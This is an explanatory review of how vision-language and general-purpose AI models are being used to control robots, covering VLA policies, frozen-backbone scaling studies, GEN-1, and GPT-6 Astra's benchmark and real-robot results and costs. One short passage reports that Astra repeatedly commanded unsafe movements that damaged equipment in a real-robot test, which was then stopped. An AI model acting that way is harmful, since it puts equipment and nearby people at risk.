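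Vedder therefore expects robots to follow language models, which became more reliable when developers added reinforcement learning after imitation. He proposes copying real scenes into a simulator, letting the policy practise there, and returning it to the real robot. This depends on simulators handling contact better than Goldberg thinks they do. Goldberg would instead use conventional engineering to put robots to work, have people step in when they fail, and learn from what the robots do. Both methods would record the policy's own mistakes, which demonstrations by skilled people mostly lack.

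## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Robot data is expensive to collect, so a policy should learn as much as possible from other sources. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a vision-language model (VLM) that can already recognise objects and interpret instructions. VLAs are therefore the main test of whether knowledge from text and images transfers to robots.

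### How to build a VLA

These policies use a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) as their backbone. A VLM produces only text, so it needs a way to output actions. RT-2 writes commands as tokens. Some policies add a small network that converts the backbone's internal activations directly into movements. Others, such as π0, add an action expert, a separate transformer that produces a chunk of commands by flow matching.

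The builders then train the policy on demonstrations. The hardest decision is how much of the backbone to train. Freezing its weights preserves what the VLM has learned but prevents the backbone from adapting to robot control. Training all of them lets it adapt, but thousands of similar tabletop scenes may overwrite knowledge that came from billions of varied images. Many builders compromise by freezing only some layers or mixing web data into the robot training.

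### RT-2

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in *RT-2*. They trained Google VLMs of 5 to 55 billion parameters on demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. They also kept training on the VLMs' original web data, a method they call co-fine-tuning.

On tasks from the training data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier Google policy with 35 million parameters trained on the same demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%, according to Google's *Speaking robot*. Brohan and colleagues also tested instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to the person with glasses or an apple to the number 3. On these, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

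RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so the comparison alone doesn't show that web knowledge caused the gain. A further experiment separated the effects of size and web knowledge. The 5-billion-parameter version did very poorly when trained on the robot data from random weights, and co-fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning on robot data alone. A 12-billion-parameter RT-2 also beat the 55-billion version at instructions involving arithmetic. Brohan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's VLM, whose pretraining had made it better at calculation. This is unusually direct evidence that a particular skill learned from text can transfer to a robot.

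However, web data taught RT-2 what to act on but did not teach it any new movements. It could pick up a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, but only because the robot demonstrations had taught it to pick things up.

### π0 and π0.5

The largest version of RT-2 ran on Google's cloud computers and issued only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) instead uses PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and adds an action expert with 300 million parameters that starts from random weights. At each layer, the expert reads the keys and values that the VLM has computed, so the large model processes its input only once per chunk of commands. π0's robot data came from seven types of robot and covered more than 68 tasks, according to *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025).

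π0.5 broadened the training mixture. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes it as a combination of robot demonstrations, vision-language data from outside robotics, and exercises in predicting meaningful descriptions. During pretraining the VLM learns to predict actions as tokens, and the action expert joins only afterwards. The experiments in *π0.5* (2025) all took place in rooms that were absent from the training data, including three real homes. Most earlier VLAs had been tested in surroundings that matched their training, so this was a harder test of what the model had learned in general.

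### Protecting the backbone

π0.5 also protects its VLM from the action expert. During training, an error in the expert's output produces a correction for every weight that contributed to it. These corrections, called gradients, would normally flow back into the VLM. The developers of π0.5 block them, a method called knowledge insulation, so that a randomly initialised expert can't damage what the VLM knows.

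Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* that this success may have a different cause. π0.5's VLM also learns to predict action tokens, so it receives information about actions even when the expert's gradients can't reach it. To separate the two effects, they trained driving policies with and without action tokens, and with and without insulation, keeping the rest of the design the same.

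When the policies predicted a route from recorded driving, insulation made little difference as long as the VLM learned from action tokens. Without the tokens, letting the gradients through reduced the average error by about a quarter. In a simulator where the policies steered, letting the gradients through increased progress along the route by about 17% with action tokens and 40% without. It also improved robot arms' performance, both with and without the tokens. Insulation therefore does not reliably improve a policy, and a VLM seems to need some training on actions.

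Training on actions can also make the backbone too specialised. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) found that a backbone trained with one type of continuous action output later worked well with that type but poorly with others. To prevent this, the researchers trained with three types at once, added image captions to the data, and froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers. They then attached a new action head, the part that produces the commands, and compared their backbone with others in the same setup. Changing only the backbone raised success by 7.6 to 21.4 points. An ordinary VLM therefore lacks part of what a VLA needs, and robot data can supply it without erasing what the VLM already provides.

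### Which VLMs make good robots

If general knowledge transfers, better VLMs should make better robot policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this by attaching the same very small action network to nine open VLMs and then training all the weights on robot data. On Calvin, a simulated benchmark, a policy attempts five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours. The score is the average number it completes:

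| Model | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 4.06 | 1.77 |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | 3.51 | 1.13 |

Pretraining on images and text clearly helped, but a better VLM did not reliably produce a better robot policy. Scores on standard question-answering tests predicted success on Calvin, but not on two other simulated benchmarks. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, performed worst on Calvin and best on one of the other two. Fine-tuning a VLM on skills that sound useful for robots, such as pointing to locations or judging distances, did not improve control.

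The vision encoder was the main weakness. Freezing it cut PaliGemma's Calvin score from 3.5 to 0.5, while freezing the word vectors hardly mattered. To test whether the simulator's artificial look was the only problem, Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM to predict action tokens from real photographs of robots. When they then froze its encoder and trained a policy on top, success in simulation rose from 28% to 46%. The original encoder had therefore been missing details that matter for control, such as the exact position of an object's edge, which a VLM doesn't need to answer most questions about a photograph.

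### ScaleVLA

The VLMs in these policies are far smaller than the best general-purpose models. ScaleVLA (Yu et al., November 2026) tests whether much larger VLMs help. The largest VLM it uses is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters. The smaller ones, from the Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 families, have 2 to 32 billion.

All the backbones stayed frozen. Each got the same action head, with the same random starting weights, robot data and training budget within each benchmark. The head takes the backbone's features from an intermediate layer, so the VLM generates no text. Differences between the policies should therefore reflect what the VLMs had learned before the robot training.

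The clearest gains came when robot data was scarce. On LIBERO Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that require the robot to follow instructions, success rates were:

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

The largest backbone did better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50. The smallest had almost stopped improving after 25, so this doesn't show that the largest always needs only a fifth of the data. The fixed training budget also favoured the large backbone. With five demonstrations and eight times as much training, the 2-billion-parameter backbone rose from 39.4% to 69.6%, while the 552-billion-parameter one stayed at about 77%. Most of the 38-point gap on these tasks therefore came from the large backbone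 learning faster. On LIBERO Long, whose tasks have several steps, a gap of about 21 points remained after both had trained for four times as long as in the main experiment.

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects and surroundings of the LIBERO tasks without any retraining. The largest backbone succeeded in 45.1% of attempts, and none of the others exceeded 31.3%. RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, also uses unfamiliar scenes:

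| Frozen backbone | LIBERO, all tasks | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

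Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. The policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, and the one with a 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 4 of 10. Every failure happened while the robot was inserting the plug. The two policies had nearly identical errors in predicting the demonstrators' commands, which again shows how poorly that error can predict success. If the policies were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

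A large backbone does not necessarily make a robot too slow. In the RoboCasa tests, the policy built on DeepSeek's model took 216 milliseconds to produce each chunk of commands, compared with 115 for a policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, and the policy uses only the first half of its layers. The policy needed four data-centre chips instead of one, however. On the real robot, it took the longest to compute commands but plugged in the charger fastest.

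### Size or better training

Besides size, ScaleVLA's largest backbone differs from the smaller ones in developer, architecture and training data. It also received about 568 tokens per observation in the RoboCasa timing tests, while the smaller backbones received 212, so it may have had a more detailed view of the scene. Any of these differences could explain part of its advantage.

Comparisons within a model family are fairer, and they show a benefit from size only in some tests. With 10 demonstrations on LIBERO Goal, success in the Cosmos-Reason2 family rose from 55% at 2 billion parameters to 70% at 8 billion and 83% at 32 billion. But under changed conditions, the 32-billion Qwen3-VL scored 22.8% and the 2-billion one 29.3%. The larger model was also slightly worse in the unfamiliar kitchens. Zhang and colleagues found no steady gain from size when they trained all the weights of Qwen3-VL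 models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. The jump on LIBERO-PRO is therefore probably due more to how DeepSeek trained its model, or to the extra image tokens, than to the number of parameters.

Each policy was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Repeating the experiment with several sizes of DeepSeek model, the same number of image tokens and multiple training runs per policy would resolve most of these uncertainties.

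Freezing every backbone may also have put the small ones at a disadvantage. π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, averaged 94.2% on the same LIBERO tasks in published results, about level with the best frozen 32-billion backbone and two points behind the 552-billion one. Its training differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that small VLMs improve a lot when their vision encoders can adapt. Their frozen models did much worse than ScaleVLA's, probably because their action network was tiny and read only one token. ScaleVLA's action network reads every token and has many layers to extract the information the robot needs.

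Whether size or training quality caused the gain matters less for the question of transfer, because in either case a general-purpose model improved a robot policy without having trained on the robot's demonstrations. However, a far smaller model trained on a great deal of robot data did almost as well. When Yu and colleagues attached the same action head to the frozen VLM from π0.5, the policy inserted the charger in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 for the largest backbone. When the charger or power strip was in an unusual position, it succeeded in 7 of 15 attempts, compared with 8. Training a small backbone on robot data may therefore provide most of the benefit of a huge general-purpose one.

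### GEN-1 and training from scratch

Generalist, the company behind GEN-0, thinks robotics will outgrow VLMs. It reports that about 99% of the parameters of its next model, GEN-1, were trained from scratch on physical data (Generalist, 2026). The company, whose staff include some of the inventors of VLAs, argues that researchers turned to vision-language training because they lacked robot data. It regards both this training and pretraining on web video as a "crutch", useful until there is enough physical data. It also argues that a model designed for robots from the start is free of choices that other developers made for other purposes.

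Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026. Its pretraining data consists of more than half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people, about 57 years of continuous playback, and contains no robot data. For each test task, the company then added about an hour of data from the robot. Generalist reports these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
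| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company also says that GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, and folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for π0 on an identical box. It acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes these results to the company and doesn't include an outside test.

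The figures show that physical pretraining is very useful, but not that vision-language pretraining is unnecessary, because none of the three columns describes a model that started from a VLM and then trained on the same half a million hours. GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning, human guidance during learning and new methods for running the model, so its improvement over GEN-0 does not come from pretraining alone. Training 99% of the parameters from scratch also doesn't rule out some knowledge from another pretrained model. In a model with 10 billion parameters, the remaining 1% would be 100 million, enough for a small pretrained image or text encoder.

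The company's later results are stronger evidence. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that had been pretraining on physical data for more than eight months. After processing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights, the model succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. With ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%. Learning from very few examples is also ScaleVLA's main advantage, so enough physical data can apparently provide this ability too.

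### Lasting knowledge or a substitute for robot data

Whether vision-language pretraining remains useful depends on how its value changes as robot data grows. Suppose starting from a VLM is worth a fixed 10,000 hours of physical data. A company with 10,000 hours would then perform as if it had 20,000, but a company with 500,000 would gain the equivalent of only 2% more data. Generalist describes this situation. But if a VLM makes every hour of physical data twice as useful, the company with 500,000 hours would match a rival that trained from scratch on a million, and the VLM would remain useful as data grew.

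ScaleVLA's results are mixed on whether a larger backbone matters less as robot data increases. On LIBERO Goal, the largest backbone's advantage over the smallest shrank from 38 points with 5 demonstrations to 10 with 50, but success can't exceed 100%, so the gap had to narrow as both policies improved. RoboCasa avoids this problem because every policy failed often, and there the largest backbone's lead over the best smaller one grew from 5 points with 30 demonstrations to 9 with 100. A hundred demonstrations per task is very little compared with GEN-1's half a million hours, so we can't predict from either trend what happens at that scale.

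Other modalities have larger datasets. In joint-training experiments by Shukor and colleagues, the advantage of starting from a language model disappeared much sooner on captions than on plain text, where the model's earlier knowledge was more relevant.

Robots probably follow the same pattern. Text and photographs contain little about how hard to press a plug into a socket, so a VLM should eventually contribute little to such skills once there are enough recordings of hands at work. But text and photographs cover what things are called and what people want done with them far more fully than any collection of recordings does. A person who asks for a drink to help them stay awake expects the robot to choose one that contains caffeine. Teaching this through demonstrations would mean recording people acting on every such fact, when a VLM has already learned many of them.

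GEN-1's published tests could not show whether it lacked this knowledge, because its robots repeated a few known tasks. In GEN-1.5's one-shot tests, a demonstration showed the robot what to do. The company has a good reason to use demonstrations, since it is easier to show how two Lego bricks fit together than to describe it. Demonstrations may be all a factory robot ever needs, but a household robot would need more, because its owner would rather ask for something than demonstrate it.

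The deciding experiment would train the same architecture on physical datasets of different sizes, from perhaps 5,000 to 500,000 hours. At each size, one model would start from a VLM and another from random weights. A third would also start from random weights but train on web images and text alongside the physical data, to test whether web knowledge matters more than pretrained weights. All three would get the same tuning effort and train until they stop improving. The tests should include precise movements and instructions about objects and ideas missing from the physical data.

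If vision-language training only compensates for scarce physical data, the three models' success rates should converge on both kinds of test as the data grows. If they converge only on precise movements, robots will keep benefiting from progress in text and images even when physical data is plentiful. Xiaomi's experiments on dataset size came close to this design, but every model they tested started from a VLM. Generalist is one of the few organisations with enough data for the full experiment.

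## General-purpose AI models that control robots directly

The policies in the previous section all learned from recordings of robots or people at work, even those that started from a vision-language model. Since September 2026, several groups have tested general-purpose models on robot control without giving them any such training. These experiments are the main evidence on whether ability transfers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in them than earlier models, and its successor has since done better still.

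### From planning to control

Language models first helped robots by planning. In April 2022, Google released SayCan, in which a language model split a job into steps, such as finding a rag and going to the spill. Other software then had to work out the movements, and Williams reports that this turned out to be the bigger obstacle. Researchers later had GPT-4 write out the path of a robot's hand, but they needed separate models to locate the objects in the picture.

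As of July 2026, general-purpose models still mostly failed at controlling robots directly. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic had language models control a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, the model received new images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several models completed none. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than the earlier Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

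### The control loop

The test of Astra by Zhang and colleagues shows how direct control works. The robot has two arms at a simulated table, and each attempt repeats these steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring, and images from three cameras, one of them on each wrist. It also receives the position, tilt and grip of both hands as 14 numbers.
2. It names a target for any of those numbers. To lower the right hand, it gives a new height in metres and leaves the other 13 alone.
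3. Ordinary software checks whether the arm can reach the target. If it can't, the software returns an error and the arm stays still. Otherwise the software calculates a path for the joints and plays it at 25 commands a second.
4. The model receives new images and a report of how far the hand ended up from the target, and chooses again.

The model can make up to 100 such choices per attempt. It gets no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it has to estimate a cup's position from flat images. It also has no command such as "pick up", because that would do part of the task for it.

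### Results on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra and GPT-5.5 50 times on each, or 2,100 trials per model, and compared the results with those of 40 public robot policies. Astra's average success rate of 22.48% put it above all of them. The table shows the average for each group of tasks, with DM0.5, the best public policy, for comparison:

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
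|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra's lead comes from two groups, and DM0.5 did better in the other three. DM0.5 would have come first if the groups had been weighted differently.

The differences on single tasks are much larger. Astra arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while every public policy stayed below 5%. It solved equations in 40% of attempts, and no public policy ever did. But the best public policy inserted tubes into a rack 59% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra, and the best at building a tower succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 2%. In one attempt at the tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching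 for the next one. On a mahjong task, Astra picked out the correct tile in at least one attempt but never completed the task, which one public policy did 90% of the time.

The comparison is not quite even. The language models, unlike the public policies, received a written description of each task from the benchmark's documentation, but the public policies had trained on robot data. The result for Astra seems solid, because Zhou and colleagues got 26.92% on RoboDojo with a different set of tools.

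They also built a benchmark to separate understanding from execution. Its tasks are easy to understand but require exact angles, or turning and moving at the same time. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. A model that fails at such tasks understands what to do, but it may predict poorly how objects behave when touched, or it may misjudge distances in the images. These tests don't distinguish between the two causes.

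Astra can correct some of its own errors. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up tasks that it had solved and repeated each one once under each of three disturbances. Astra still solved six with the camera images mirrored and three with every movement knocked off course by about 10 centimetres. It solved four with the coordinate axes reversed and no explanation given, and in one of these its output included a note partway through that its forward and backward estimates were the wrong way round. Eight tasks are too few to show which disturbance was worst, but a memorised sequence of movements would probably have failed under all three.

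### Demonstrations and more steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests how well Astra can do under generous conditions, using twelve benchmarks that cover arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and navigation. The researchers let Astra analyse the training demonstrations that ordinary policies learn from. For each task, it wrote a package of notes, reference movements and small programs, which it could consult during the test. Astra's weights stayed the same. The researchers also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps.

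Success on RoboDojo reached 81.9%. Most of the gain came from the extra steps. The paper reports that they roughly tripled the success rate, so Astra must have scored about 27% with demonstrations and the usual step limit, not much more than Zhang and colleagues measured without demonstrations. With the extra steps, Astra completed about three quarters of the attempts it had previously left unfinished, and precision tasks gained the most. Its poor precision is therefore partly a failure to get things right the first time, since with enough tries it detects that the tube has missed the hole and moves it.

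Elsewhere, demonstrations raised success within the usual limit from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single demonstration from a different arrangement of the same task, success fell. Over 340 matched attempts, it dropped from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and hand positions, and to 12.9% with a text description. They suggest that the model may have copied positions that didn't fit the new scene. A package built from many demonstrations, with programs that adapt the movements, may avoid this, though it helped less as the test tasks became less like the demonstrated ones.

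The 81.9% is not comparable with the public policies' scores, because those policies had only the usual number of steps. It is also weaker evidence than the 22% that ability transfers, because Astra could consult task-specific robot data, although none of that data changed its weights.

### Real robots

Real robots can't retry so freely. Zhang and colleagues stopped their official real-robot test because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. In real-world trials by Zhou and colleagues, Astra reliably picked up and placed objects, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall and failed some of the more constrained tasks entirely.

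*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the same pattern on eight robot configurations, from a single arm to a humanoid. Astra grasped objects on a table well but had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It also moved a camera to see what it needed for the next step. The two changes that worked well in simulation were hard to repeat on real robots, because somebody has to record the demonstrations, and an arm that pushes a tube against a rack ten times may break the tube or the rack.

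Results depend heavily on the task. Toropov, who works for a company that sells training data, reports that Astra selected the right object in 90% of attempts with a real two-armed robot, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model in late November finished about one in ten of the hardest tasks in a real-robot version of RoboDojo. The Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Williams that Astra's ability had shocked people in robotics but was "not very useful" yet.

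### Humanoids and ready-made controllers

How well a model controls a robot depends as much on the controls it is given as on the model. Berman and colleagues tested this with a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Models could set the motors directly, write a program to do so, train a controller, or steer a pretrained one. No model got the humanoid up from the floor. Staying balanced would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds. They did much better when a pretrained controller kept the robot on its feet and the model only chose where to go.

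Later models can do more with a humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

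The failures resemble those on RoboDojo. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in all the navigation tests. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. A piano key stays in place and works wherever the finger lands on it, whereas a plate can slip and a shirt changes shape.

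Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the movements to other software. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) connected Astra to a real G1 robot with ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot cleared up coffee bags and spoiled cartons, and used stored images to fetch medicine that was out of view. This is a good test of planning and memory, but it shows little about whether Astra can control a hand.

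A general model can also supervise a dedicated policy. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robot maker Galbot had π0.5 propose movements, which Astra could accept or replace. The team tried this on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone (published results) | 16% |
| Astra alone | 26% |
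| Astra supervising π0.5 | 48% |

Astra changed only 14% of the movements, mostly leaving π0.5 to do what it had learned. In July, Berman and colleagues had found that a supervised policy did slightly worse overall than the same policy alone, though the loss was small with the best supervisors. The tasks and policies differ, but supervisors have probably improved since then. On ten simpler tasks from another benchmark, mainly picking up and placing objects with one arm, pairing the models had no advantage over using Astra alone. Astra succeeded in 98% of attempts alone and 92% with π0.5, while π0.5 alone, which had no training on those tasks, succeeded in 36%.

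### Cost and delay

In most simulations, time stops while the model computes its next choice, which hides how long the computing takes. The Galbot team measured that time for a humanoid moving along an obstacle course. A 30-second attempt needed 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes of computing. The robot did not reach the goal in any of five attempts.

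Delay matters less for an arm bolted to a table, which can wait, unless something else is moving. On RoboDojo, Astra missed an object on a conveyor belt because the object had moved on. The twelve-benchmark study also tried a new kind of test, in which the simulation keeps running while the model computes, and found that Astra's images were sometimes out of date before it acted on them. Dedicated policies are far quicker. Even the largest one in the ScaleVLA experiments needed only about a fifth of a second for each chunk of commands.

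Direct control is also expensive. In the Galbot team's RoboDojo tests, Astra used 1.132 billion tokens over 50 attempts when working alone and 625 million when supervising π0.5. Nearly all the tokens in such runs are earlier context that the model processes again at a discounted price, so the twelve-benchmark study estimates the cost at about a dollar per million. At that price, working alone would cost about $23 per attempt and $87 per success. Supervising π0.5 was more reliable and would cost about $12.50 per attempt and $26 per success.

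Playground estimates that finishing one task from the hardest real-robot set takes about $115 in tokens and 30 minutes. Only one attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes, and most of the money is spent on failed attempts. A model that succeeded nine times in ten at the same price per attempt would finish a task for about $12. Playground forecasts that success rate within a year if progress continues at its pace since September, but only about a quarter of tasks finished if progress returns to its two-year average. The faster pace is based on less than three months of progress, which is very little evidence for a one-year forecast.

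Astra's speed and size would remain problems even if it failed less often. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Having a large model supervise a fast local policy, as in the Galbot team's tests, therefore looks more practical for now. But Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movements well.

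### Coding skill and robot skill

Playground runs an index that rates robot policies by their odds of outscoring each other on shared benchmarks. For two years, the leader's odds of beating π0, the best policy of October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are about 100 to 1. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, 43% of tasks now have a policy that succeeds in at least 80% of attempts, up from a quarter three months ago.

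General-purpose models account for most of this jump. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days and now hold the first two places. Dedicated robot models are still improving, but at the slower pace of the previous two years.

Much of the language models' skill at controlling robots seems to come from programming. They work as coding agents, writing and running code, so models that program better should also control robots better. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between robot ratings and scores on 13 coding benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

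An Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot shows how programming skill can help a model control one. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 later did everything the human teams had managed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team, but that this is far from solving robotics. Connecting to a machine and writing its control program are ordinary software work, so progress in coding carries over almost automatically.

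### Possible robot training

The newest models are much better at controlling robots than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to language models released before October and measured how far later models were from it. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend, or about nine times the expected odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above, or about three times. GPT-6.2 Sol is 237 points above, but its rating comes from a single robot benchmark. Adjusting for a measure of general ability barely changes the gaps for Astra and Fable.

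Playground believes that the laboratories have begun fine-tuning their models for robots, though it acknowledges that its results can't identify the cause. The timing is consistent with that explanation. Between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two Gemini 4 models, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. The second of these, Gemini 4 Carbon, almost matches GPT-6.2 Astra in coding but is still close to the trend, so the upper limit of the coding scale alone can't explain the gap.

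Another possibility is that some general skill other than coding improved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports large gains on tasks that depend on seeing where things are. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find an item in a screenshot, Astra scored 92.7%, against 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it scored 95.9%, against 83.3%. Locating a button on a screen is much like locating a cup that a robot has to pick up.

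This could explain why Astra's robot control improved so suddenly while its general ability did not. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, 53 against 47. OpenAI's table, which uses a different version of the index, shows a gap of 0.3. On RoboDojo, by contrast, Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5, an older model. None of these studies tested whether pointing skill predicts robot skill across many models, though such a test would be inexpensive.

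The laboratories have disclosed little about whether these models were trained on robot data. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra doesn't mention robots, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has no section on robotics. The company's summary of Astra's training data, discussed earlier, doesn't rule out robot commands written as text. Some people at OpenAI were interested in robot control, since one of its robotics employees made the bridge-painting demonstration the week after the launch. Anthropic is clearer about its older models. In July, months before Claude Fable 5.2, Berman and colleagues described what a chat model with "no robotics training" could do. That doesn't establish whether the newest model had any.

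Whether GPT-6.2 Astra trained on robot tasks determines which kind of transfer its results demonstrate. If it did not, its 22% on RoboDojo is transfer of ability, and robots will improve as general-purpose models do, even if no laboratory tries to improve them. If it did, its lead is evidence of transfer of knowledge. That would still be striking, since a modest addition to a general model's training would have beaten companies that work only on robotics. But further progress would then depend on how much robot training the laboratories chose to do and how good their simulators were.

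The case for transfer of ability is therefore stronger for the earlier models. The correlation between coding and robot control covers 21 models from several companies, and programming skill plausibly explains it. GPT-6 Astra was also much closer to the coding trend than its successor. But the correlation alone can't show that better coding ability improves robot control, because newer and larger models tend to be better at both.

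Outsiders could learn more by testing the models on a robot built after they were trained, with an unfamiliar body and newly invented commands. Berman and colleagues used the same idea for their pinball game. If GPT-6.2 Astra kept its 382-point lead over the coding trend on such a robot, the skill would be general, whatever its source. If most of the lead disappeared, it probably came from training on familiar robots and simulators.

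## How evenly general-purpose models improve across modalities

General-purpose models that program better also tend to control robots better, and programming helps directly with controlling robots. It is less obvious that models should get better at understanding images as they get better at text and code.

### One number for many benchmarks

Researchers often summarise a model's results with a common factor, a single hidden quantity that predicts its scores on many tests. Suppose three models get these scores:

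| Model | Coding | Maths | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 30 |

If the three models have an ability g of 0, 1 and 2, the formulas 40 + 10g for coding, 30 + 15g for maths and 20 + 5g for vision reproduce all nine scores, so one number per model is enough. If model C had scored 20 in vision, the formula would miss by 10 points, and describing the gap would take a second number. The three tests rank the models in the same order, although maths improves three times as fast as vision. Scores can therefore share a strong common factor even when improvement is very uneven.

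Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis to look for a common factor in the data behind Epoch's index of 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. But the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights mostly test text, code and maths, so the factor describes general ability with language better than ability across modalities.

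The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks that take many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics puzzles and very hard maths. Vision was therefore one of the main things that the general factor left unexplained. The component was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

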